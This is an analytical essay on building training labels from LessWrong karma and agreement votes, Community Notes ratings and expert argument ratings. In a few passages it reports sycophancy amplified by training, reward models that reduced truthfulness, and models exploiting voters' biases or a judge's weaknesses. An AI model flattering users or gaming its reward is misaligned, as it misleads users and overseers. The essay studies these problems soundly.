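Nobody has published a measurement of how much readers' agreement with a comment affects their karma votes on LessWrong. Anyone training or testing a model on the forum's arguments must still turn the votes into a label. They can use karma as it stands, use the agreement score to adjust it, or keep only the comments that readers upvoted despite disagreeing.

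The argument for using both scores is that a preference alone gives a model too little information. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes this point about reward models, which score text so that another model can learn from the scores. If raters show which answer they prefer but not why, a reward model can pick up their biases without anyone knowing what it has learned. If the model has a separate term for a bias, people can find and change that term, and the agreement score is a rough attempt at one.

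### Three ways to build a label

Karma alone is the simplest label. It reflects everything that voters reward, including the popularity of a conclusion, and it is available for comments from before 2022.

The second label is a residual, meaning what remains of the karma score after subtracting what agreement predicts. A researcher fits a straight line to many comments,

predicted karma = *a* + *bA*,

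and labels each comment with its actual karma minus the prediction. This removes endorsement, but it also removes some of the credit a comment earned for being right, because readers tend to agree with claims that are true.

The third label comes from the EA Forum reader who wanted to sort comments by −*K* × *A*. He argued that a comment with high karma and strong disagreement can't have gotten its karma from agreement. He thought it more likely that the comment changed people's minds a little or that they thought the argument deserved more attention. A researcher using this label would keep only comments with positive karma and negative agreement.

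Suppose the fitted line is 4 + 0.5*A*. The labels then treat three invented comments very differently.

| Comment | Karma | Agreement | Predicted karma | Residual | Kept by the third label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular view, well argued | 12 | 14 | 11 | 1 | No |
| Careful dissent | 8 | −9 | −0.5 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Weak dissent | 3 | −12 | −2 | 5 | Yes |

The popular comment ranks first by karma but last by residual, below a weak dissent that few readers valued. The third label excludes the popular comment and puts the two dissents in the same group.

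The EA Forum reader's reasoning has a gap, because someone whose mind a comment has fully changed will probably vote to agree with it. A comment that wins over most of its opponents therefore ends up with positive agreement and is filtered out. The remaining arguments are ones that people admired without being persuaded, though these can still be useful. *Voting results for the 2024 Review*, which reports LessWrong's latest annual vote on its best older posts, names Zack Davis as the reviewer whom voters disagreed with most. Its author says that at least one of Davis's reviews influenced his own vote, which few reviews did.

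The third label may also depend as much on the kind of thread a comment appears in as on the kind of argument it makes. A reader of *Overall karma vs agreement karma* noticed that the EA Forum's most extreme examples came mostly from heated controversies.

### A model of the three labels

A small model shows when each correction helps. Let *T* be how true a comment's claims are, *C* how clear and careful it is, and *P* how much readers favoured its conclusion before they read it. The three are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To keep readership out of it, treat both scores as averages per voter. Then

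*A* = *T* + *P* and *K* = *T* + *C* + *hA*,

where *h* is the strength of the halo effect, the spillover from agreement into karma. With *h* = 0.5,

*K* = 1.5*T* + *C* + 0.5*P*,

which has a variance of 1.5² + 1² + 0.5² = 3.5. If quality means truth plus care, *T* + *C*, its variance is 2 and its covariance with karma is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The correlation between karma and quality is therefore

2.5 / √(3.5 × 2) ≈ 0.94.

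For the residual, the slope of the line is the covariance of *K* and *A* divided by the variance of *A*, or (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. Subtracting *A* from *K* leaves

*R* = 0.5*T* + *C* − 0.5*P*,

with a variance of 1.5. Its correlation with *T* + *C* is 1.5 / √(1.5 × 2) ≈ 0.87, so the correction has made the label worse.

If quality means care alone, the result reverses. Karma correlates with *C* at 1/√3.5 ≈ 0.53 and the residual at 1/√1.5 ≈ 0.82. These are the figures for other values of *h*:

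| *h* | Karma with *T* + *C* | Residual with *T* + *C* | Karma with *C* | Residual with *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

If quality includes truth as well as care, the residual is the better label only when *h* is greater than 1, meaning that a point of agreement adds more than a point of karma through the halo alone. It is the better label even without a halo if quality means only care.

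The regression slope is always *h* + 0.5, so the residual columns don't change. The halo added *hA* to karma, and the regression removes that plus another 0.5*A*, because truth raises both scores. A researcher who knew *h* could subtract *hA* and recover *T* + *C* exactly. One who has to guess *h* should guess low, because subtracting 0.5 too much does as much damage as leaving in a halo of 1.

Researchers can't infer *h* from the correlation between the two scores alone. In this model, the correlation is 0.76 when *h* = 0.5. It is also 0.76, or 2 / √(5 × 1.4), on a forum with no halo where voters give truth twice the weight of care (*K* = 2*T* + *C*) and prior opinions vary less (*P* has a variance of 0.4). On that forum, switching from karma to the residual would lower the correlation with *T* + *C* from 0.95 to 0.76. The right correction therefore depends on what the researcher means by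 quality and on a halo that nobody has measured, and researchers can't determine either from the two scores alone.

The third label selects comments with positive karma and negative agreement. In the same model, these make up about 11% of comments if *T*, *C* and *P* follow normal distributions and *h* = 0.5. The table gives each group's averages in standard deviations from the mean of all comments.

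| Group | Share | Truth | Care | Prior opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvoted and agreed with | 39% | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Upvoted but disagreed with | 11% | 0.17 | 0.94 | −0.77 |

Truth and care add up to nearly the same total in both groups (1.06 and 1.11), but the second group is much more careful than average and only slightly more accurate. Its conclusions are also unpopular, so a model could learn to recognise unpopular conclusions instead of care.

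The choice of bad examples matters. If a researcher compares comments that readers upvoted but disagreed with to all other comments, the two sets differ by 0.87 in prior opinion and only 0.19 in truth. If the bad examples are instead comments that readers both downvoted and disagreed with, the difference shrinks to 0.27 in prior opinion and grows to 0.95 in truth. But such comments can be hard to find. In the thread about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, none of the 126 comments had negative karma, so a researcher would probably have to use disagreed-with comments whose karma was merely low.

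### What happens when a model trains on the label

A small bias in a label can grow when a model is trained to score well on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose a model endorses the belief with probability *p*, and the reward for endorsing it is higher on average by *g*. If *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, then for gentle training

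change in *p* ≈ *β* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*.

With *β* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.4, a model that endorses a belief 50% of the time moves to about 55%, while one that endorses it 95% of the time moves by about 1 point. Training therefore changes the endorsement rate most where the model is undecided, which is worrying for open questions about alignment.

By the same logic, a model rewarded with karma would drift towards what LessWrong's readers already believe, as long as *h* is above zero. The residual has the opposite fault because it contains −0.5*P*, which would reward a model for reaching unpopular conclusions. A researcher who used the residual to protect dissent could end up training a contrarian model.

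Shapira and colleagues propose a gentler correction. They subtract only the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its level before training, whereas the regression subtracts everything that agreement predicts, whether or not it does harm. But their penalty relies on prompts in which the user's belief is known to be false, and there is no list of which disputed claims in alignment research are false.

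### Limits of the votes themselves

So far, the scores in the model have measured readers' opinions exactly. With few voters, scores contain random error, which affects the residual more than karma because the residual combines the errors of two scores. Adding random error with a variance of 1 to each score lowers karma's correlation with care from 0.53 to 0.47 and the residual's from 0.82 to 0.56, which removes most of the residual's advantage.

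Vote weights make the problem worse than the number of voters suggests. Suppose nine people cast one-point votes and a member with 10,000 karma casts a strong vote worth 9. The effective number of voters, if everyone is equally prone to error, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

18² / (9² + 9 × 1²) = 324/90 = 3.6.

Voters also choose what to read and which votes to cast, so the averages describe only the people who voted. Even a representative average may not match any individual reader's judgment. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) separates how people assess research on each criterion from how much they value that criterion, and reports that an individual's taste can differ substantially from the population's. Two LessWrong readers could agree on how true and careful a comment is and still disagree about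 how much karma it deserves.

A better label would link each reader's karma vote to their agreement vote, for example by averaging the karma votes of people who disagreed with the comment. This would hold endorsement roughly constant and show whether a +8 and a −9 came from the same readers. The public can't compute this label. LessWrong's guide to its interface for AI agents describes an option to list who left each reaction, but no equivalent for votes. Comments that the same reader has marked as both "Strong Argument" and "Disagree" might be a partial substitute, but nobody seems to have collected them.

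Karma partly reflects things that have little to do with the argument, such as timing and the author's reputation. *Talking to the crowd* controlled for timing on Reddit by ranking comments within sets of ten that people posted consecutively in one thread within a short period. This would work on LessWrong too, but it would mean discarding many comments. The same study concluded that reputation was not a dominant factor in which comments got high karma, whereas the 89-week experiment with hidden names found that identity could matter a great deal. Fame might matter a lot or a little on LessWrong, so a careful researcher would check whether results hold when no author contributes more than a few comments.

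Length is another candidate. *Norms and features for the Forum* reports that EA Forum posts with at least 125 karma averaged 2,600 words, against 1,235 for all posts, but considers the correlation probably too weak to support a conclusion. Good evidence may also take longer to present. Half of the comments in *lesswrong 260509*, the 2026 crawl of LessWrong, have 60 words or fewer. Many of these will be thanks, questions and jokes, which a collection of arguments should leave out whatever their scores.

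Correcting for the influence of earlier votes requires more data than a final score. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) tries to correct votes on an answer's helpfulness for both herding and the advantage of appearing near the top of the page. An earlier method it discusses reweights votes using the order in which they arrived. The LessWrong crawl has only each comment's total at the time of collection, so that method can't be applied to it.

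Adjusting karma for agreement doesn't help when voters miss a mistake. One EA Forum member reported that once or twice a month he saw a fairly highly upvoted post whose reasoning was clearly wrong, even given only what its author probably knew. At least sometimes, the post's karma began to fall after he explained the problem in a comment, which he took to mean that readers hadn't noticed it before. If he is right, a post's label can depend on whether a good critic had time to comment.

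### Models trained on forum votes

Several groups have trained models on votes from other sites, with mixed results. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. It labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's score, which adjusts for community size. A small language model with about a billion parameters, trained to predict this label from the conversation, was right for 71% of the comments it hadn't seen.

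They then used its predictions as a reward to train six other models, once on ordinary chat data and once on Reddit conversations. One of their tests was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model resists common misconceptions. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Before training | Trained on chat | Trained on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
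| LLaMA 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less truthful when they trained on chat, even though they never saw Reddit's text. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself reduces accuracy in every condition, but the three Pythia models became more truthful when they trained on Reddit conversations. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly in all twelve cases, so the models had probably not just forgotten what they knew. A control, such as a reward trained on shuffled labels, would have helped, because training on almost any measure of style might have made the models somewhat less truthful.

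The models also got slightly better at recognising humour, as one would expect if Reddit's voters like jokes. After training on chat, five of the six became less likely to flatter a user's opinions, though the change was not statistically significant. A reward based on what a community endorses can therefore make a model less truthful without making it more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

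The most useful result for choosing a label came from a second reward model, which also received each comment's community and time of posting. It predicted Reddit's votes better, but training with it left Falcon 1B more toxic and more sycophantic than before any of this training. The effects on Pythia 1B were mixed. The extra information evidently helped to predict karma but did little to identify good replies.

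Votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gave better results than votes from Reddit or Quora. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model separately on 800,000 pairs of answers from each site, with the higher-voted answer in each pair as the preferred one. The StackExchange version scored highest on all five sets of comparisons from elsewhere. On RM-Bench, which includes answers with deliberately inserted errors, it scored 72.5, compared with 60.7 for Reddit and 60.9 for Quora. When they trained larger models on up to 15 million StackExchange pairs, the models kept getting better at spotting flawed answers.

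So votes can teach a model to notice errors, at least where voters can notice them. A programmer on StackExchange can run the suggested code before voting. LessWrong's readers may have similar expertise, but they have no comparable way to test answers to the central questions of alignment.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations rather than votes as the measure of a community's judgment. Each training example is a pair of papers, given as titles and abstracts, with a label for the one that received relatively more citations. Researchers often cite work they think is wrong, so citations may depend less on endorsement than upvotes do. However, citations depend heavily on how many people work on a subject, and forum comments are rarely cited.

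Nobody appears to have published a model trained on agreement scores from LessWrong or the EA Forum. The closest proposals use karma instead. One LessWrong member proposed training a model on all the site's posts and comments and their karma, so that it could write comments on unpublished drafts and discard the comments it predicted would get low karma. Someone replied that LessWrong's team was already trying something like this internally. Another member suggested rewarding a model directly with upvotes on its posts, and someone replied that the model could earn upvotes by exploiting readers' biases or just by posting a lot.

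LessWrong may have enough data to adapt an existing language model. It has more than 900,000 comments, and Scott and Roberts adapted a model with about 360,000 examples. According to *Proposal for improving the global online discourse*, however, LessWrong's data would be enough to train only a small and not very capable predictive model. A dataset of only alignment arguments with a reasonable number of both kinds of vote would be far smaller, and perhaps better suited to testing a model than to training one.

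### Checks of karma against other judgments

LessWrong's annual review provides one check on karma, because members vote on posts again at least a year later. For the review of posts from 2018, a member calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and the review vote. Excluding one post that readers had heavily downvoted because of who wrote it raised the correlation to 0.425. The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and then became unclear, which another member took as weak evidence that very popular posts attract upvotes because they are already popular. A third pointed out that people vote in the review for posts they have read, which are more likely to be those with high karma. Part of this modest correlation may therefore reflect which posts people had read.

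The EA Forum's figure is similar. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared the top 150 posts in the forum's Decade Review with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. More than half of the 150 review posts were missing from the karma list. He gave all the missing posts a rank of 1,000, and the result depends a good deal on that choice. He thought karma did acceptably well, but worried that it favours posts the typical member can follow over specialised criticism that few can verify.

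*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compared karma with estimates of the research value each post had produced, and found a correlation of 0.4. The sample was only eight posts, all prize winners. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be negative or strongly positive.

The reviews aren't independent of karma either. In LessWrong's 2024 review, 363 people voted, and the site weighted their votes by the strong-vote power they had earned through karma. Of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, 196 received at least one review and a positive total. Hindsight makes the review a more considered judgment than an upvote when a post first appears, but it covers about 4% of posts and no ordinary comments.

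Language models can grade posts in large numbers. In work published with Brooks, Alejandro Botas had models rate the "epistemic quality" of every fourth EA Forum post since 2024 on a scale from 1 to 10. The grades correlated better with karma when the models were more capable and when the instructions were more careful. Botas concluded that the grades tracked real quality to some extent, and asked readers whether one could tune such graders on karma.

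He acknowledged that a post's text may reveal who wrote it, which would help predict karma but have no bearing on quality. One reader suspected that the models were responding to tone and complex language, which would also correlate with karma. Another noticed that the models had given a particularly high grade to a news update with job listings. Botas replied that the models' quality grades correlated more with karma, while their controversy grades correlated more with the number of comments, so the grades were at least measuring two different things.

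The second reward model in *KARMA* predicted votes better but worked less well as a training signal, which is a reason for caution about his proposal. All of these checks used posts, which had no agreement vote under the 2022 rules, so they can't show whether the residual would have done better than karma.

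## Community Notes and expert ratings as alternatives

LessWrong relies on readers to separate quality from agreement themselves. X (formerly Twitter) instead collects one rating from each reader and uses a statistical model to remove the effect of the reader's viewpoint. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, has experts grade arguments by hand under detailed instructions. Both methods produce labels, and both need a way to handle beliefs that the judges share.

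### How Community Notes uses one vote

In X's Community Notes program, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The program began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and an early rule recommended notes that 84% of raters found helpful. Raters who shared a viewpoint could meet that threshold by themselves if they were a large enough majority.

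Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the same difficulty that karma has. Large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. Their model therefore predicts the rating that reader *u* gives note *n* as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*.

- *μ* is the overall mean, which reflects how readily people call notes helpful in general.
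- *iᵤ* is the reader's leniency, since some people rate nearly everything as helpful.
- *iₙ* is the note's helpfulness, meaning the support that leniency and viewpoint can't explain.
- *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the viewpoints of the reader and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

Community Notes counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar viewpoint values without anyone entering their politics. In the core version of the system, X shows a note to the public if its helpfulness value reaches about 0.4.

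Suppose eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, assume all raters are equally lenient and the overall mean is zero. The ratings below are averages for each group.

| | Eight raters (+1) | Two raters (−1) | Raw mean | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0 |

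For note A, helpfulness plus viewpoint must equal 0.9 and helpfulness minus viewpoint must equal 0.1, so helpfulness is 0.5 and viewpoint is 0.4. Note A has the higher raw mean because the larger camp likes it, but note B has the higher helpfulness because both camps like it.

The same calculation raises the score of a careful dissenter's note. If the eight raters give it 0.3 and the two give it 0.9, its raw mean is 0.42, but its helpfulness is 0.6. It still ranks below note B, which nobody objected to.

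The real algorithm also penalises large values, so that a few ratings don't produce extreme scores. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses settings from X's public code, in which the penalty is five times heavier on helpfulness than on viewpoint. With both camps present, this hardly changes the example (note A gets 0.49 and note B 0.68). But high ratings from one camp alone add little to a note's helpfulness score. If only the eight raters from the larger camp had rated note A, the algorithm would have split their 0.9 into about 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.75 for viewpoint.

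Wojcik and colleagues tested the results outside the rating system by showing notes to randomly chosen participants in a survey of Twitter users and measuring whether they still agreed with the misleading claims. Notes the algorithm had selected improved understanding, and people with different political views found them helpful. There is no comparable evidence for karma, because the checks so far mostly compare one set of votes with another.

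### Weaknesses that researchers found in 2026

A model that gives each person one viewpoint score can represent only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two scores per person. The first corresponded to the left-right divide, and the second, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely independent of it. Adding the second score improved predictions of ratings that weren't used to fit the model, but adding a third helped little.

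Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second dimension and only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been worse, because their helpfulness stayed low even in the model with two dimensions. But in the model with one dimension, they look like notes that few people liked, and the model doesn't show the strong support they had from one end of the second dimension.

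In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) are wary of adding dimensions because a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, so extra dimensions may fit noise. The test on unseen ratings suggests that X has enough data for two dimensions, but a smaller site might not have enough to estimate even one well.

Even on X, most notes never get a verdict. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that 88.1% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025 still had the status "needs more ratings". Some had plenty of ratings but fell between the thresholds for "helpful" and "not helpful". In small language communities, the main problem is a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per note constant,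 the Greek figure rose to 11.68%.

Goyal and colleagues criticise the model because, after adjusting for leniency and viewpoint, it gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones. Their version estimates how closely each person's ratings follow note quality and gives more influence to people whose ratings follow it more closely. On heavily rated notes, it matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. "Accuracy" here means consistency with other ratings, because nobody knows the notes' true quality.

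Since September 2022, X has also granted or revoked contributors' right to write notes based partly on whether their ratings match the final verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) argues that this pushes people in the minority to vote with the majority. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after it, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

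That drop may have come from people avoiding subjects where they might end up on the losing side, since controversial posts also received relatively fewer notes after the change. The ratings can't rule out a more favorable explanation, that the rule taught partisans to judge notes on their merits, but the decline in notes fits it less well. Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more influence to people whose ratings are predictable once the model accounts for viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the verdict. They did not check whether the published notes were true.

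Coordinated voting is another risk. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, showed that a group acting together could create a false appearance of agreement between camps. X has since added countermeasures. LessWrong is a less tempting target than a network where notes can affect an election, but somebody will have a reason to manipulate any label that people know about.

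### What LessWrong would need to use the method

The model requires each person's votes on many different comments. X publishes its ratings and code, so university researchers could refit the model. LessWrong votes are anonymous, so the team would probably have to run the calculation itself and release only each comment's helpfulness score.

Sparse voting would be a bigger obstacle. Andreou and Sirivianos excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, and the remaining notes averaged about 91 ratings. Many LessWrong comments would probably have fewer than five votes once the team removed the authors' automatic upvotes.

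Negative karma also seems to be rare on LessWrong, as in the thread about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers who dislike a comment often scroll past without rating it. If nearly every karma vote is positive, the votes contain little information about who disagrees with whom.

Agreement votes could fill this gap. LessWrong could estimate each member's viewpoint from their agreement votes, then use those viewpoints to analyse the karma votes. The helpfulness term would be the karma a comment earns from people on every side. This could preserve more of the credit a comment earns by being right than regression on agreement scores does. If a true claim persuades both sides, their upvotes stay in the helpfulness term, and the model removes only the support that depends on viewpoint.

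The method can't correct for a belief that both camps share. In the running example, the commenter assumes that what is true of small models is also true of large ones. Suppose half her readers expect hidden goals in future systems and half don't, but nearly all of them make the same assumption. Both halves may rate her comment 0.8. Because the votes show no disagreement to correct for, the model would then give the comment a helpfulness of 0.8, even though the assumption is questionable.

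This would matter more on LessWrong than on X, because people who join a forum about reasoning and AI tend to share more beliefs than the users of a large social network. A view held by 98% of members would have almost no opposing camp, so agreement with it would look like helpfulness. Conversely, if one camp cannot accept a correct argument's conclusion and rates it 0.1, the argument gets at most 0.55, even if the other camp gives it a perfect score.

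### Expert ratings of arguments

Redwood Research's Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset covers questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, such as those in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues start from the idea that it is easier to judge an argument in context than its conclusion. People who disagree about utilitarianism, for example, can often agree on which objections to it are serious.

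Each item pairs a position, which may be one sentence or a long essay, with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on each of seven criteria.

| Criterion | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? |
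| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Strength multiplied by centrality measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. A complete refutation (1) of a claim that supports a quarter of the case (0.25) scores 0.25. Raters start the overall rating from this product, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

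One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. In it, Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is wrong because the premise only reports what she believes. Another is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

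Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a reader who voted based on agreement could have upvoted both. The three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the sound one scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic language model, gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

Several of the instructions are meant to keep raters from treating agreement as a sign of quality. A critique gains no strength by pointing out that most philosophers reject the position, and it gets a low score if it merely expresses disagreement. Raters must also imagine that they haven't seen the objection before, so that a good one doesn't lose points for being familiar. By default, they don't see where a critique came from, though they can often tell when a language model wrote it.

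### How far the experts agree

To test the ratings, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, not because others disagreed.

Most large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart. Many had arisen because raters read the position or the critique differently, or had different ideas about how much detail a refutation needs. The raters also came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. LessWrong's voting system is meant to get voters to separate quality from agreement in the same way, but one case is weak evidence that they can, and this one took experts, a rubric and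 a long discussion.

One of the three large disagreements that remained was about a thought experiment meant to show that poverty limits a person's freedom. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that whether a thought experiment seems convincing often depends on which conclusion a person already accepts, so the ratings also reflect some agreement with the conclusion.

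*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Cooper's judgment matters more than anyone else's because she had rated all but 16 of the critiques. Every critique has at least one rating, so at most 679 (46%) can have a second. Any blind spot of hers would therefore affect most of the dataset, and the colleagues who checked her work may share some of her assumptions.

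The ratings also take a lot of time. Rating a short position and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, and according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, some critiques take more than half an hour. At ten minutes each, 2,140 ratings take about 360 hours, not counting the meetings. Rating all of LessWrong's comments at that speed would take one person about 75 years of full-time work.

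### Models that judge arguments

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are somewhat noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Redwood's researchers built with Anthropic. A test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent and a test of decision theory make up 20% each. If an ideal model scored 85 on LMCA and 100 on the others, its index would be 91. As of 10 August 2026, the best score was 73.6, from Claude Opus 5. Its LMCA score must be at least 56, because perfect scores on the other two tests would add only 40 points to the index. The best LMCA scores were well below 85, but the researchers loosely expected models to start approaching that limit within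 about a year.

The expert's ratings can also be used to train a model as a judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to predict the expert's rating without writing out any reasoning. The paper measured how often the model put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the expert's ratings. If the expert gave the two critiques 0.8 and 0.3, a wrong order counted as an error of 0.5.

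Training reduced this error in all five ways of dividing the data, and closed about half the gap between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Three passes through the training data were too few. In a longer run on one division of the data, with only 262 critiques for training, the error on unseen critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053. The Reddit reward model described earlier needed about 360,000 examples. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a few hundred careful labels can evidently improve a model a lot.

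Most of the improvement was in spotting bad critiques, especially those written by language models. Of the 58 model-written critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the original model rated 29% at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model rated none that high. The improvement persisted on paraphrased critiques, which were used to check whether the model had learned to distrust a certain style of writing. This rules out simple memorization of the wording, but not reliance on other superficial cues.

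Testing the judge on unseen critiques can't reveal a bias in the expert, because the judge is scored against the same person's ratings. If Cooper tended to underrate arguments for some conclusion, a judge that did the same would score better. The team also expects that a model trained to get high scores from the judge would learn to exploit its weaknesses. A judge trained on karma would have both problems, but Redwood's researchers can at least check which criterion lowered a score and ask someone else to rate the critique.

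### Choosing between votes and experts

The three methods have different strengths as sources of labels for alignment arguments.

| | Two-axis voting | Community Notes | LMCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Readers vote for free | Readers rate for free, but the model needs many ratings per note | Usually 5–15 minutes of expert time for a short item |
| Number of judges | Any member, though often only a few per comment | About 91 per note on average in the 2026 refit | One for more than half the critiques, up to six for others |
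| Protection against endorsement | Depends on voters keeping the judgments apart | Removes differences between camps, but not beliefs they share | Rubric, independent ratings and some discussion, but mostly one person's judgment |
| Alignment topics | Extensive, on comments since June 2022 | Notes correct posts on X and rarely argue about alignment | Some, alongside philosophy and politics |

Early on, in November 2025, only a small minority of LMCA's items were about AI safety or decision theory, though the team planned to add more. Researchers must also ask for access, which partly limits who can check the labels. LessWrong has far more arguments about alignment than any group of experts could rate, so experts may be most useful for testing the votes.

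A LessWrong post and a critical comment on it fit LMCA's format of a position and a critique. Two experts could rate 300 such comments in about 100 hours, at ten minutes per rating. If karma correlated at 0.4 with their average rating, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.49, or somewhat wider if many of the comments came from the same threads. The researchers could also get a first estimate of the halo effect by checking whether comments with more agreement get more karma than others that the experts rated equally good.

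The experts should not see the scores or the authors' names. They should come from both sides of the disputes and record their own views before rating, so that anyone using the labels can check whether the experts favoured arguments for conclusions they already held.
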